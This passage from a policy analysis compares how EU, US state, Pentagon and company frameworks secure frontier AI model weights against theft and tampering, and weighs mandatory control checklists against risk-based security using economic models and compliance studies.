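The defaults vary in precision. The six-month limit on access checks is easy to audit, but "regular software updates and patch management" has no deadline. By comparison, CISA now gives US agencies three days to fix the worst flaws. Signatories must frequently test their systems by attacking them "as appropriate", but the defaults don't define a passing result. The appendix also doesn't require an air gap or a hardware cap on outbound data, both of which the SL5 draft requires against the strongest state attackers. A company whose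 Security Goal included those attackers would need to do much more than the appendix lists.

The security commitment does not apply to a model if a more capable one has freely downloadable weights. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. It also means the duty to protect an older model can lapse as open models improve.

The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Signatories must send it a report on each model by the time they put the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The report describes the Security Goal and all the controls, explains how far they align with guidance such as RAND's 2024 report, and justifies any substitutes. Outside security reviews are a default control only where a company's internal expertise is inadequate, so the AI Office may have little evidence beyond the company's own account.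 The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and the government intended it to contribute to an international standard.

### California and New York make companies follow their own plans

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

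SB 53 requires the company's framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, but the company picks the standards. The law does not name any control the company must have, any attacker it must stop or any minimum level of protection. This makes SB 53 a management-based rule with a disclosure requirement.

Companies are legally required to comply with the frameworks they publish. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer that promised hardware login keys for all staff, then exempted its contractors, would be easier to sue than one that had promised "appropriate authentication". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025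 assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Companies can also change their framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and they can redact details to protect their cybersecurity. They can write one framework for the law and keep their voluntary policy separate, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy.

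California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a frontier model, the developer would have no duty under this part of the law to tell the state unless the theft led to death, injury or another harm the law lists. California will therefore collect little systematic data on stolen weights, even if developers report everything they must. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

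The law covers tampering as well as theft, but companies have less guidance on tampering. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, found no framework that sets security levels for preventing secret changes to a model, as RAND's framework does for theft. They recommended that NIST write voluntary guidance covering the whole development process.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to SB 53. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the earlier text with one modelled on SB 53, including the same item on unreleased weights. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The Act requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" and to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53.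 But it uses the same narrow definition of an incident, so New York will not hear about most thefts either.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

New York differs more in who oversees the companies. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will receive incident reports and can write rules to implement the act. The act specifically allows the office to consider further reporting and publication requirements but does not mention minimum controls, so if the office tried to impose a checklist, it would probably face a legal challenge. Illinois's duty to guard models against theft and tampering begins on the same day as New York's act.

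### Security through Pentagon contracts

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of AI systems that the department acquires, and to use procurement rules to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover weights, source code, training data and methods.

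Section 1513 requires a risk-based framework, with security proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk if someone stole or tampered with the system. For the AI systems most attractive to highly capable attackers, the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks. Those networks use baselines drawn from NIST's SP 800-53. The Pentagon could therefore give a few developers a long list of controls, even though the law requires a risk-based framework. But the Secretary must also weigh the downsides of slowing AI development, which could lead to much lighter requirements.

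The law sets no deadline for the framework. It did require a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* points out. There was no public sign of a framework or a new contract rule by early December.

Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on its contractor certification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), as far as feasible, but in July 2026 the department suspended the scheme's next phase, which would have brought in outside assessors, and set up a task force to review the whole programme. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department is relying on self-assessments and some government-led checks in the meantime. More than half of the respondents to its consultation supported the pause, but they included many of the firms that would have had to pay for the assessments.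 The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the review by arguing that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that CMMC checked contractors only at a single point in time.

A rule that works through contracts can also miss important developers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, to use frontier AI on its classified networks. If Anthropic does no work that falls under section 1513, the section's requirements will not apply to it, however valuable its model weights are to thieves.

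The Senate bill in Vincent's report would close part of the information gap that the state laws leave. Companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, even if no one had been hurt. The bill's security guidance is voluntary, so the bill would not create a mandatory control list either.

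### The export rule that never took hold

The US government had already tried to attach security conditions to model weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule best known for its limits on AI chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models with openly published weights were exempt, and companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception.

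The rule added security standards for storing such weights abroad. Data-centre operators that wanted broad permission to import advanced chips also had to meet FedRAMP's requirements for high-impact systems, or equivalent controls, and further conditions on physical security, staff and suppliers. The FedRAMP requirements are only one part of RAND's SL4 benchmark. The rule was probably the closest the United States has come to a mandatory checklist for protecting weights, but it dealt with exports, so a developer that kept its weights in the United States would not have had to meet the storage standards.

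The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. Companies therefore never had to operate under it, and it produced no evidence on whether its conditions would have prevented thefts. A licensing regime for AI development could have restored such conditions, but an executive order of June 2026 explicitly rejected the idea that security requires one, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

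### What the developers promise

Because the law fixes so few controls, much depends on the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise stronger security when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, but they define "stronger" differently. The table compares their 2025 versions, which set the pattern, although the companies revise these documents often. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry.

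| Framework | Attackers | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (ASL-3 standard) | Includes criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state operations. Excludes state operations aimed at Anthropic and insiders with access to the systems that process weights | Names broad areas, such as access control and monitoring, and expects independent testing |
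| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (High standard) | Has no graded list. OpenAI models its own threats | Names general measures, such as encryption, network separation, multi-factor login and outside audits |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | Follows the RAND level that it recommends for each capability | Adopts RAND's goals and principles, but not its benchmarks |

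Anthropic stated most explicitly which attackers it did not expect to stop. It excluded targeted state operations, reasoning that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to those states' ability to do harm. That reasoning is weaker if a state passes the weights on or if someone steals them from the state. Anthropic also narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard to a model.

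When Anthropic activated the standard, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on outbound bandwidth. These went well beyond the policy's general wording, but describing current practice does not commit the company to keeping every control. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that Anthropic later released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same standard.

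Google DeepMind's framework uses numbered security levels (SLs), which makes its goals easier to compare with outside advice. It recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or chemical weapons, and SL4 for those that could automate AI research. But SL2 is meant to stop only one capable professional working from outside. Google may protect its models much better than that in practice. It presented these levels as recommendations for the whole field, and said its own adoption would depend partly on whether other developers adopted them too.

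Under all of these promises, the stronger security standard does not apply if the company decides that its model is below the threshold for a dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most companies qualified important actions with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

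Those percentages depend heavily on the scoring criteria, which some of the same researchers had helped to develop. They also measure what companies wrote down, so a company with excellent security and a short policy would score badly. The criticism of the thresholds does not depend on the scoring, though. If outsiders cannot tell when a threshold has been crossed, they do not know when a company is supposed to provide the stronger protection.

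The SaferAI researchers also estimated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that firmer commitments are feasible. But they found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that several judged risk partly relative to their competitors. If every company can relax its security when a rival does, security across the industry may fall to the level of the least careful developer.

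Outside the legal duties in Europe and California, the companies mostly check themselves. They can hire outside auditors, but the companies generally choose the scope of the audit and decide what to publish. Internal checks are also limited in the companies' written frameworks. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer.

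## Theoretical arguments for and against fixed lists

Laws and company policies mostly let frontier developers choose their own controls. Economists, risk analysts and security professionals have long disagreed about whether organisations should have that choice, and have argued mainly from models and hypothetical examples. Some of their models involve profit-seeking criminals and others involve terrorists, but none involves an intelligence service copying an AI model's weights.

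### Attackers and the routes left open

The main argument against a fixed list is that an adaptive attacker will study the defence and use whatever route it leaves open. Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled this as a game in which a defender protects one asset against 25 possible attacks, each with its own countermeasure. In every round, the defender chooses which attacks to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest one still open if it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, while the defender has only estimates.

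In the paper's numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack costs the attacker an expected $15,000, and each successive one costs $1,000 more. A defender with perfect information blocks the 11 cheapest attacks and suffers no attacks, because the rest would cost the attacker more than they would bring in. If the defender's estimates are slightly off and it has only one chance to invest, it blocks 12 and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. If its estimates are very poor, it buys no protection and suffers an attack in every round.

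A defender who can add countermeasures later does better. Even with very poor estimates, this defender starts with seven, waits to see which attacks come, and then blocks those, suffering attacks in 15.7% of rounds.

Fraud on British payment cards followed a similar pattern. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without presenting a card faster than the banks had foreseen.

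The model partly supports both sides. A list that never changes resembles the single investment, and attackers will find whatever its writers misjudged. But a very uncertain firm may rationally buy no protection, which a mandatory list would prevent. The best strategy in the model is to wait for attacks and fix what failed. That makes sense when each attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value, but much less sense for a file that a thief needs to copy only once. Böhme and Moore also note that they count only the defender's losses, so a strategy that is rational for the firm may still be bad for the public.

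How much a fixed checklist protects a developer depends on the attacker. Suppose there are 38 routes to a developer's model weights, the number of attack vectors on RAND's list, and the developer fully complies with a mandatory checklist that completely blocks 34 of them. An attacker who picks a route at random gets through 4 times in 38, or about 11% of the time, while one who can find and use an open route always gets through.

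The list works only against attackers who cannot use any of the four routes it leaves open. If all four were side-channel attacks, which RAND's experts considered out of reach for criminals, the list would stop criminals but not the most capable intelligence services. If one of the four were bribery, a well-funded gang could use it. Even an attacker with only an independent 10% chance of being able to use each route has a 34% chance of being able to use at least one.

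Supporters of lists can reply that a company's own risk assessment also leaves some routes of attack open, because no company has the resources to block them all. But anyone can read a mandatory list, and companies that do only what it requires all have the same gaps, so an attack that works on one of them would probably work on the others.

Publicity can also help the defence. Brown and Cox (2011) note in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that credible information about countermeasures can convince an attacker that an option is not worth trying.

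### Ageing lists and work for the auditor

Lists also go out of date, as the old patching deadline for pipeline operators did. Risk assessments do too, but a company can redo its own assessment at any time, whereas updating a list requires a legislature to amend the law or an agency to reissue the rule. A formula like the one CISA now uses for patching deadlines should last longer than a fixed number, because the deadline it produces changes with the facts about each flaw.

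Another objection is that lists draw effort towards the audit. The legal scholar David Thaw interviewed security chiefs at large organisations in healthcare, finance and other industries. In *A Flexible Approach to Cybersecurity Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, he writes that one of them received an order to "encrypt all the laptops" but no extra resources. Thaw worries that such orders can succeed by taking effort away from other security work.

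The diversion can do more harm when controls depend on each other. *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2016) includes this dependence in its analysis of mandatory minimums. For example, a law might require a developer to log every access to its weights. The logs would be of little use if the developer paid for them by dismissing the people who read them. A good audit result could hide that loss, because organisations often mistake high audit scores for strong security, according to *Compliance Cautions* (2020), a study of three compliance standards.

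However, the effort that a list diverts may not have gone into security otherwise. Thaw argues that flexible rules lead to a "race to the bottom" unless regulators enforce specific requirements, because organisations underfund their security plans or never write them. Only field data can establish how often companies adopt listed controls just for show.

### The case for due care

A practical argument for fixed lists is that they are easy to check. An auditor judging whether a company's risk assessment is reasonable has to know a good deal about the company's systems and its likely attackers, and may then have to argue with people who know more. But if lists favour what is easy to check, they may leave out important matters of judgement, such as whether the network is well designed.

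A list also makes it harder for a company to excuse accepting security vulnerabilities. The security consultant Donn Parker argued this in a March 2007 column, which Chuvakin (2009) excerpts in *Donn Parker’s “Risks of Risk-Based Security” Summarized*. Parker wrote that managers deal with risks every day, so justifying security as risk reduction makes it "too easy to accept security vulnerabilities" in exchange for other benefits.

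Parker thought companies could easily justify spending against virus attacks and other continuing losses, because they can calculate the return from experience. He said rare attacks such as espionage and sabotage were different, because their frequency depends on unknown enemies with unknown skills and aims, who may switch to another weakness when they find one closed. TaoSecurity's *Risk-Based Security is the Emperor's New Clothes* (2006), a blog post endorsing an earlier version of the argument, repeats Parker's story of a security chief who admitted doing his risk assessments backwards.

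Parker's alternative was due care, which he called diligence. A company would obey the law, use well-known good controls, do better than similar organisations, and keep evidence that it had done so. It would not have to estimate the probability of an attack. Diligence is broader than a checklist, but a checklist is an obvious way to write down what it requires.

Critics replied that due care only hides the estimates. In TaoSecurity's *Marcus Ranum Highlights from USENIX Class* (2007), one objection is that people who follow good practice still make "wild guess" decisions about risk without acknowledging them. *Why I'm Skeptical of "Due Diligence" Based Security*, a post on Adam Shostack's blog, argues that if risk management is infeasible, security by due diligence is a fantasy too. The SecurityInfoWatch trade article *The End of Risk Analysis?* criticizes one proponent of due diligence as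 inconsistent for wanting companies to follow the law except where it called for a risk assessment.

The writers of a list also have to guess at the risks, as critics point out. But a mandatory list shifts that guess from a company, which may gain from a low estimate, to a public body, which has less reason to underestimate. This helps if the company's estimates are self-serving, though it may do harm if the public body knows much less than the company.

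Parker's approach also works only if a developer has careful peers to copy. No developer could reach SL5 in 2024, so even one with better security than all its competitors might have been unable to stop the strongest attackers.

### Rare attacks and coarse ratings

Parker's doubts about estimating rare attacks have a simple statistical basis. Suppose five developers have each gone five years without a known theft of weights. If the true chance of theft were 2% a year for each developer, this would happen about 60% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, it would happen about 98% of the time. The record is therefore weak evidence for choosing between two estimates that differ by a factor of 20, and undetected thefts would make it even weaker.

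The problem is smaller for common attacks. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* reviews studies that try to measure cyber risk and concludes that typical and extreme cyber losses are not exceptional. It also finds that a firm's security helps explain whether attackers compromise it, once researchers account for the threats it faces and its exposure to them. These findings are good evidence that cyber risk can be measured, but they rest on incidents that happen often enough to study.

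Many organisations avoid precise probabilities by using a risk matrix, a grid that combines a rating for likelihood with one for severity. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a grid can rank risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, applying a US military scale to two fuel leaks. The first spills one ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency. The small spill is rated negligible in severity and the large one marginal or critical, so the first leak scores as a medium risk and the second as a high one. But the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

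Cox accepted that risk matrices can be very useful when more likely events are also more severe. But in a passage quoted by the software company Wolters Kluwer, Cox wrote that they can be "worse than useless" when likelihood falls as severity rises. Security risks often follow the second pattern. A developer might receive mostly harmless phishing emails every day, while a theft of its weights would be rare and very damaging. The developer could replace the ratings with numbers, but it would again need the probabilities that it lacks.

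### Attackers who respond to the assessment

A common formula calculates risk by multiplying threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage it does). Several official methods for protecting American infrastructure from terrorists used this formula when Cox (2008) wrote *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*. Cox argued that the formula can direct money to the wrong defences, partly because it does not account for how attackers react.

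Multiplying the chance that a server is vulnerable by the chance that someone attacks it gives the chance of a successful attack only if the two are independent. Suppose a server is vulnerable on one day in ten and someone attacks it on one day in ten. The product is a 1% chance of a successful attack on any given day, but an attacker who watches the server and strikes only when it is vulnerable succeeds on 10% of days.

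A risk assessment can even make its own predictions wrong. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard. The attacker uses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely never happen.

Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things the defender doesn't know. In another of their examples, both sides believe that an attack would have a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can afford either a strong defence at one port, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or a weaker defence at both, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at either.

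Standard analysis predicts an attack on B and recommends a strong defence there. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack would work. On Brown and Cox's figures, the expected deaths are as follows:

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
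| Weaker at both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

In the last column, the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work. A defender who does not know what the attacker can learn might choose the option with the smaller worst case, which is the weaker defence at both ports. Brown and Cox recommend this method, called robust optimisation, when the defender cannot determine the attack probabilities. As SecurityInfoWatch describes, Cox's 2008 paper also proposed a two-stage approach in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly.

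Barry Ezell, a defender of the formula, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot allow for knowledge that only the attacker has. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more favorable to the general idea, calling threat, vulnerability and consequences a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking down risk. These positions are compatible because the National Academies described risk as some function of the three, not necessarily a simple product.

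Cox's criticism does not by itself support checklists, because their writers also have to predict attackers and cannot adjust the list each time an attacker learns something new. But the port example favours broad protection over reliance on one forecast, and a long list is one way to make companies provide that protection. One bad formula does not justify dismissing risk assessment, which also includes robust optimisation.

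### Whose losses count

Even a company that estimated every probability correctly might spend too little, because it would weigh only its own losses. The standard model of how much a firm should spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their notation, L is the firm's loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack, and v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. S(z, v) is the chance that it succeeds after the firm spends an amount z. The firm chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

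[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

A firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. For two broad classes of the function S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. They also found that a firm may do better to protect moderately vulnerable information than extremely vulnerable information, which can be too expensive to secure.

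*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, describes a firm with a 20% chance of losing $100 million, or an expected loss of $20 million. The guide assumes that spending z million dollars divides that chance by 1 + z. The first million then cuts the expected loss by $10 million, the second by $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by exactly $1 million. The firm should stop there, having spent 20% of its original expected loss.

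Active Cyber (2026) still describes the model as a widely applied benchmark, but the model rests on strong assumptions. It covers one period and one threat, and assumes that the firm is risk-neutral and cannot change the chance of an attack. It also assumes that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before and that the attacker does not respond to the defence. Later researchers found exceptions to the 37% ceiling when they changed the assumptions about S. Gordon and Loeb said that the model was not intended for national or public assets, or for losses that could be catastrophic. A frontier model's weights may belong in one or both categories.

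The original model also leaves out losses to other people. In an invented example, a theft of weights has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost the developer $5 billion and the public another $50 billion. A control costing $80 million a year would halve that chance to 1%.

The control would save the developer 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million a year. That is less than the control's $80 million cost, so the developer declines. Society as a whole would save 1% of $55 billion, or $550 million a year. An honest and correctly calculated risk assessment would therefore lead the developer to refuse a control whose benefit to society is nearly seven times its cost.

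The 37% ceiling gives the same contrast. The developer's expected loss is $100 million a year, so the ceiling on its spending is about $37 million. Including the public's losses raises the expected loss to $1.1 billion and the ceiling to about $405 million. The control's price of $80 million is between the two ceilings.

A law could require the control, or it could make the developer pay for some of the public's losses. In this illustration, liability for $3 billion of the $50 billion would be enough for the developer to break even on the control. But liability would work only if the victims could trace the harm to the theft and the developer could afford to pay.

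A mandate can also be wasteful. If the control costs $80 million, it is worth requiring only if the yearly chance of theft is above about 0.29%. A regulator would not need a precise estimate to tell whether the chance is 2% or 0.29%, but five years without a theft at five developers would not be enough evidence even for that. A list may spare the company from estimating probabilities, but its writers still need at least rough estimates.

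The US Council of Economic Advisers also argued in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that private companies can rationally underinvest in security when others bear some of the losses. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) tested a related idea in a simulation of ransomware attacks. The simulation started with 5,000 defenders and 50 criminal groups, and used industry data to set wealth, ransoms and recovery costs. Defenders who had to invest at least 2% of their resources in security each round did better overall than defenders who were free to choose what was best for themselves.

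Hastings and Sethumadhavan blame poor coordination among the defenders, since each one already made the best decision for itself. Their result supports minimum spending against ransomware gangs, which is different from a list of controls. A company could meet the 2% minimum and spend all of it on the wrong things. The simulation also doesn't include an attacker who wants to copy an asset secretly rather than collect a ransom.

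### Who chooses the residual risk

When a company follows a checklist, its remaining risk comes mainly from attack routes that the checklist's writers left open because they did not foresee them, thought them too expensive to block, or assumed a weaker attacker. The writers therefore set that risk for every company that follows the checklist, perhaps without realising it. A company can comply without assessing which attackers could still get in.

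Under a risk-based framework, the remaining risk includes anything the company failed to notice or decided was not worth the cost of reducing. In the example of the $80 million control, the developer could accept a 2% yearly chance of theft and still pass an ISO 27001 audit. The public would bear ten-elevenths of the loss from a theft but have no say in the decision.

A law can require controls whose public benefit clearly exceeds their cost and leave the company to assess the remaining risks. Thaw favours a similar mixture of flexible planning duties and some specific requirements to make organisations put enough resources into security. Such a law could force the developer that declined the $80 million control to adopt it, and the developer's own assessment might reveal attack routes that the law's writers had missed. But the government would still have to decide which attackers the rules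 should stop, because a company could otherwise choose an attacker it already knew how to defeat.

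## Controlled tests of standards, controls and certifiers

Researchers can test some claims about fixed lists without waiting for real attacks. They can search a standard's text for gaps, work out which known flaws its controls would block, or plant flaws in a system and see whether inspectors find them. Unlike breach records, these tests don't depend on anyone having noticed an attack. But they measure weaknesses rather than thefts, and most of them concern outsiders attacking ordinary organisations over the internet.

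### Perfect compliance with three standards

*Compliance Cautions*, by the computer scientist Rock Stevens and colleagues, appears to be the first systematic search for security gaps in several compliance standards. The researchers assumed that an organisation followed every requirement to the letter and did nothing more, then looked for what could still go wrong. This assumption rules out a common explanation for breaches at certified companies, that they had not really complied. The assumption is also fairly realistic, since all four compliance experts who later checked the findings had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists.

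The study covered the Internal Revenue Service's rules for agencies that hold federal tax data, version 3.2 of PCI DSS, and one document from the security rules for the North American electric grid. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, first read the tax standard independently. For each problem, they recorded the exact phrase and explained how following it could lead to poor security. They kept only the findings they all agreed on. They dropped 15 findings from the tax standard, 11 because a later passage filled the gap and four because they disagreed.

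They then measured how consistently they had judged the tax standard's controls, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. They scored 0.815, and anything above 0.8 counts as high. Three people then read the card standard and four others read the grid document, and both groups scored about 0.8.

They found 148 security concerns and sorted them by four root causes:

| Root cause | Meaning | Tax data | Payment cards | Electric grid |
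|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data vulnerability | Following the rule exposes sensitive data | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Unenforceable control | Nobody can enforce the rule as written | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Under-defined process | The rule omits details that security depends on | 27 | 29 | 20 |
| Ambiguous specification | Readers can interpret the rule in different ways, some of them unsafe | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| All concerns | | 81 | 46 | 21 |
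| Controls examined | | 309 | 851 | 79 |

About half of the concerns were under-defined processes. For example, the tax standard required agencies to check the destruction of every third piece of electronic media, regardless of how much data each piece could hold. One rule in the card standard required penetration tests but did not specify who had to fix the flaws they found, or by when. A card-industry assessor told the researchers that organisations often put off the repairs until the last weeks before an inspection. A company could therefore comply while leaving a known flaw open for months. The European code's default control on software updates has a similar gap.

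Two other rules in the card standard discouraged security. They added audit checks only for organisations that had a certain optional safeguard, so an organisation could avoid the checks by not having it. The researchers thought the practical effect was small. The effect could be larger if a law for AI developers required audits of bandwidth caps only at companies that had installed them.

Nearly half of the concerns about the tax standard came from a single section, which the tax agency had copied from an edition of NIST's SP 800-53 that NIST had since updated twice. RAND's benchmarks and the SL5 draft also build on NIST documents, so a legislator who adopted either would face the same difficulty. Copying NIST's text into a law would preserve its mistakes, while referring to the latest edition would let NIST change companies' legal duties.

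Counts of concerns are a poor way to rank the standards. The grid document has about 27 concerns per 100 controls, almost the same as the tax standard, yet the researchers judged it the strongest of the three and the tax standard the weakest. Standards also differ in how finely they divide their requirements into controls, which affects the rate. The researchers' risk ratings are weak evidence too, because they came from the kind of likelihood and severity matrix that Cox criticised.

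### What the experts confirmed

The researchers wanted people who worked with the standards to check their findings. *How to Hack Compliance*, a companion paper on methods by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, describes how they contacted about 20 people through old business cards and personal contacts. Four experts took part. Two officials at New York City's cybersecurity agency assessed the findings on the tax standard, and a different expert assessed the findings on each of the other two standards. The researchers showed them only 49 of the 148 concerns to keep the survey to about 90 minutes.

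| Standard | Experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 2 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 1 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

"Confirmed" meant an expert had seen the problem or its effects in a real organisation. "Plausible" meant the expert had not seen it but thought it could occur elsewhere. Neither verdict required evidence that an attacker had exploited the weakness.

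The experts confirmed 73% of the concerns they assessed, but that rate may not hold for all 148, because the researchers gave priority to the most serious ones. The experts assessed 25 of the 28 concerns rated high or extremely high and only 24 of the other 120. The results also depend heavily on who assessed the concerns. The card expert confirmed 18 of 20, while the grid expert, who had helped write the grid rules, confirmed one of nine. He said that other documents in the same set of rules covered some of the gaps. With only one expert for each of those two standards, the study can't show whether the grid rules are better or their expert was more lenient.

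The New York officials rejected two concerns because the city did more than the standard required. For example, it encrypted whole tax records, which protected names that the standard left out. Another agency could comply with the standard and still leave those names unprotected. The experts' jobs depended on these standards, which may have made them reluctant to find fault, but people who already doubted the standards may have been more willing to volunteer.

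*Compliance Cautions* is good evidence that an organisation can comply fully and still have serious weaknesses. It is not evidence that checklists work worse than risk-based frameworks, because the researchers did not also test a framework on the assumption that a company does only the minimum required. Under ISO 27001, that minimum might be very little for a company that had rated its risks as low.

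The study also gives some support to the argument that audits divert effort from security. New York's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one inspection, and the grid expert said electricity companies often spend a year. Some of that work presumably improved security, but the researchers did not measure how much.

The grid expert raised another problem the researchers had missed. The rules require fewer controls at smaller power producers, so an attacker can use public information to find the sites with the weakest requirements. A law that assigned AI models to security levels could create the same problem if it made developers publish each model's level.

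### No channel for reporting a flawed standard

Software companies often have a process for receiving reports of security flaws, but the researchers found no equivalent for standards. They tried to reach the tax agency nine times in three months and received only automated replies. Of the bodies they contacted that catalogue software vulnerabilities, one replied that it could only assign numbers to flaws in a specific piece of software, and two others considered standards outside their responsibility. Some staff at the Department of Homeland Security were interested, but the department's external affairs office told them to stop communicating with the researchers.

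The card industry was more responsive. The group writing the next version of PCI DSS accepted the findings through a member organisation and had already decided to extend the standard beyond the part of the network that holds card data. The grid expert promised to raise the findings too, but the next revision was years away. He added that grid companies could be fined for weaknesses they reported themselves, which discourages them from looking for them.

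A mandatory list of controls for frontier AI developers would need a better process for correcting gaps. Attackers could learn where to look from a published report of a gap, so developers would need a private way to report it and a regulator able to change the list quickly.

### Known flaws and five basic controls

A list of controls can have many gaps and still stop most ordinary attacks. Such, Ciholas and colleagues (2019), in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, tested how much protection the five controls in Cyber Essentials provide. They sampled 200 known vulnerabilities, of which 137 were relevant to the systems of four hypothetical small firms. The controls at least partly mitigated all but two of the 137 (98.5%).

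The researchers concluded that the controls seem to work well against the threats they were designed for, which are remote attacks with commodity tools. This result is useful for a small firm worried about criminals who try the same tools on thousands of targets.

The 98.5% figure is much less useful for predicting how often a determined attacker would fail, because such an attacker would look for the remaining two flaws instead of choosing at random. It also includes flaws that the controls only partly mitigated. The sample could not include flaws nobody had yet discovered, which RAND's experts expected well-funded attackers to use.

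The study also assumed that firms installed updates promptly, so it counted an update that removes a flaw as a success even though a real firm might install it too late. The 98.5% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate for firms that keep up with their updates. Insurers' claims records are a better guide to what happens when attackers choose the targets and firms are sometimes slow to update.

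### Testing the scanners behind card certificates

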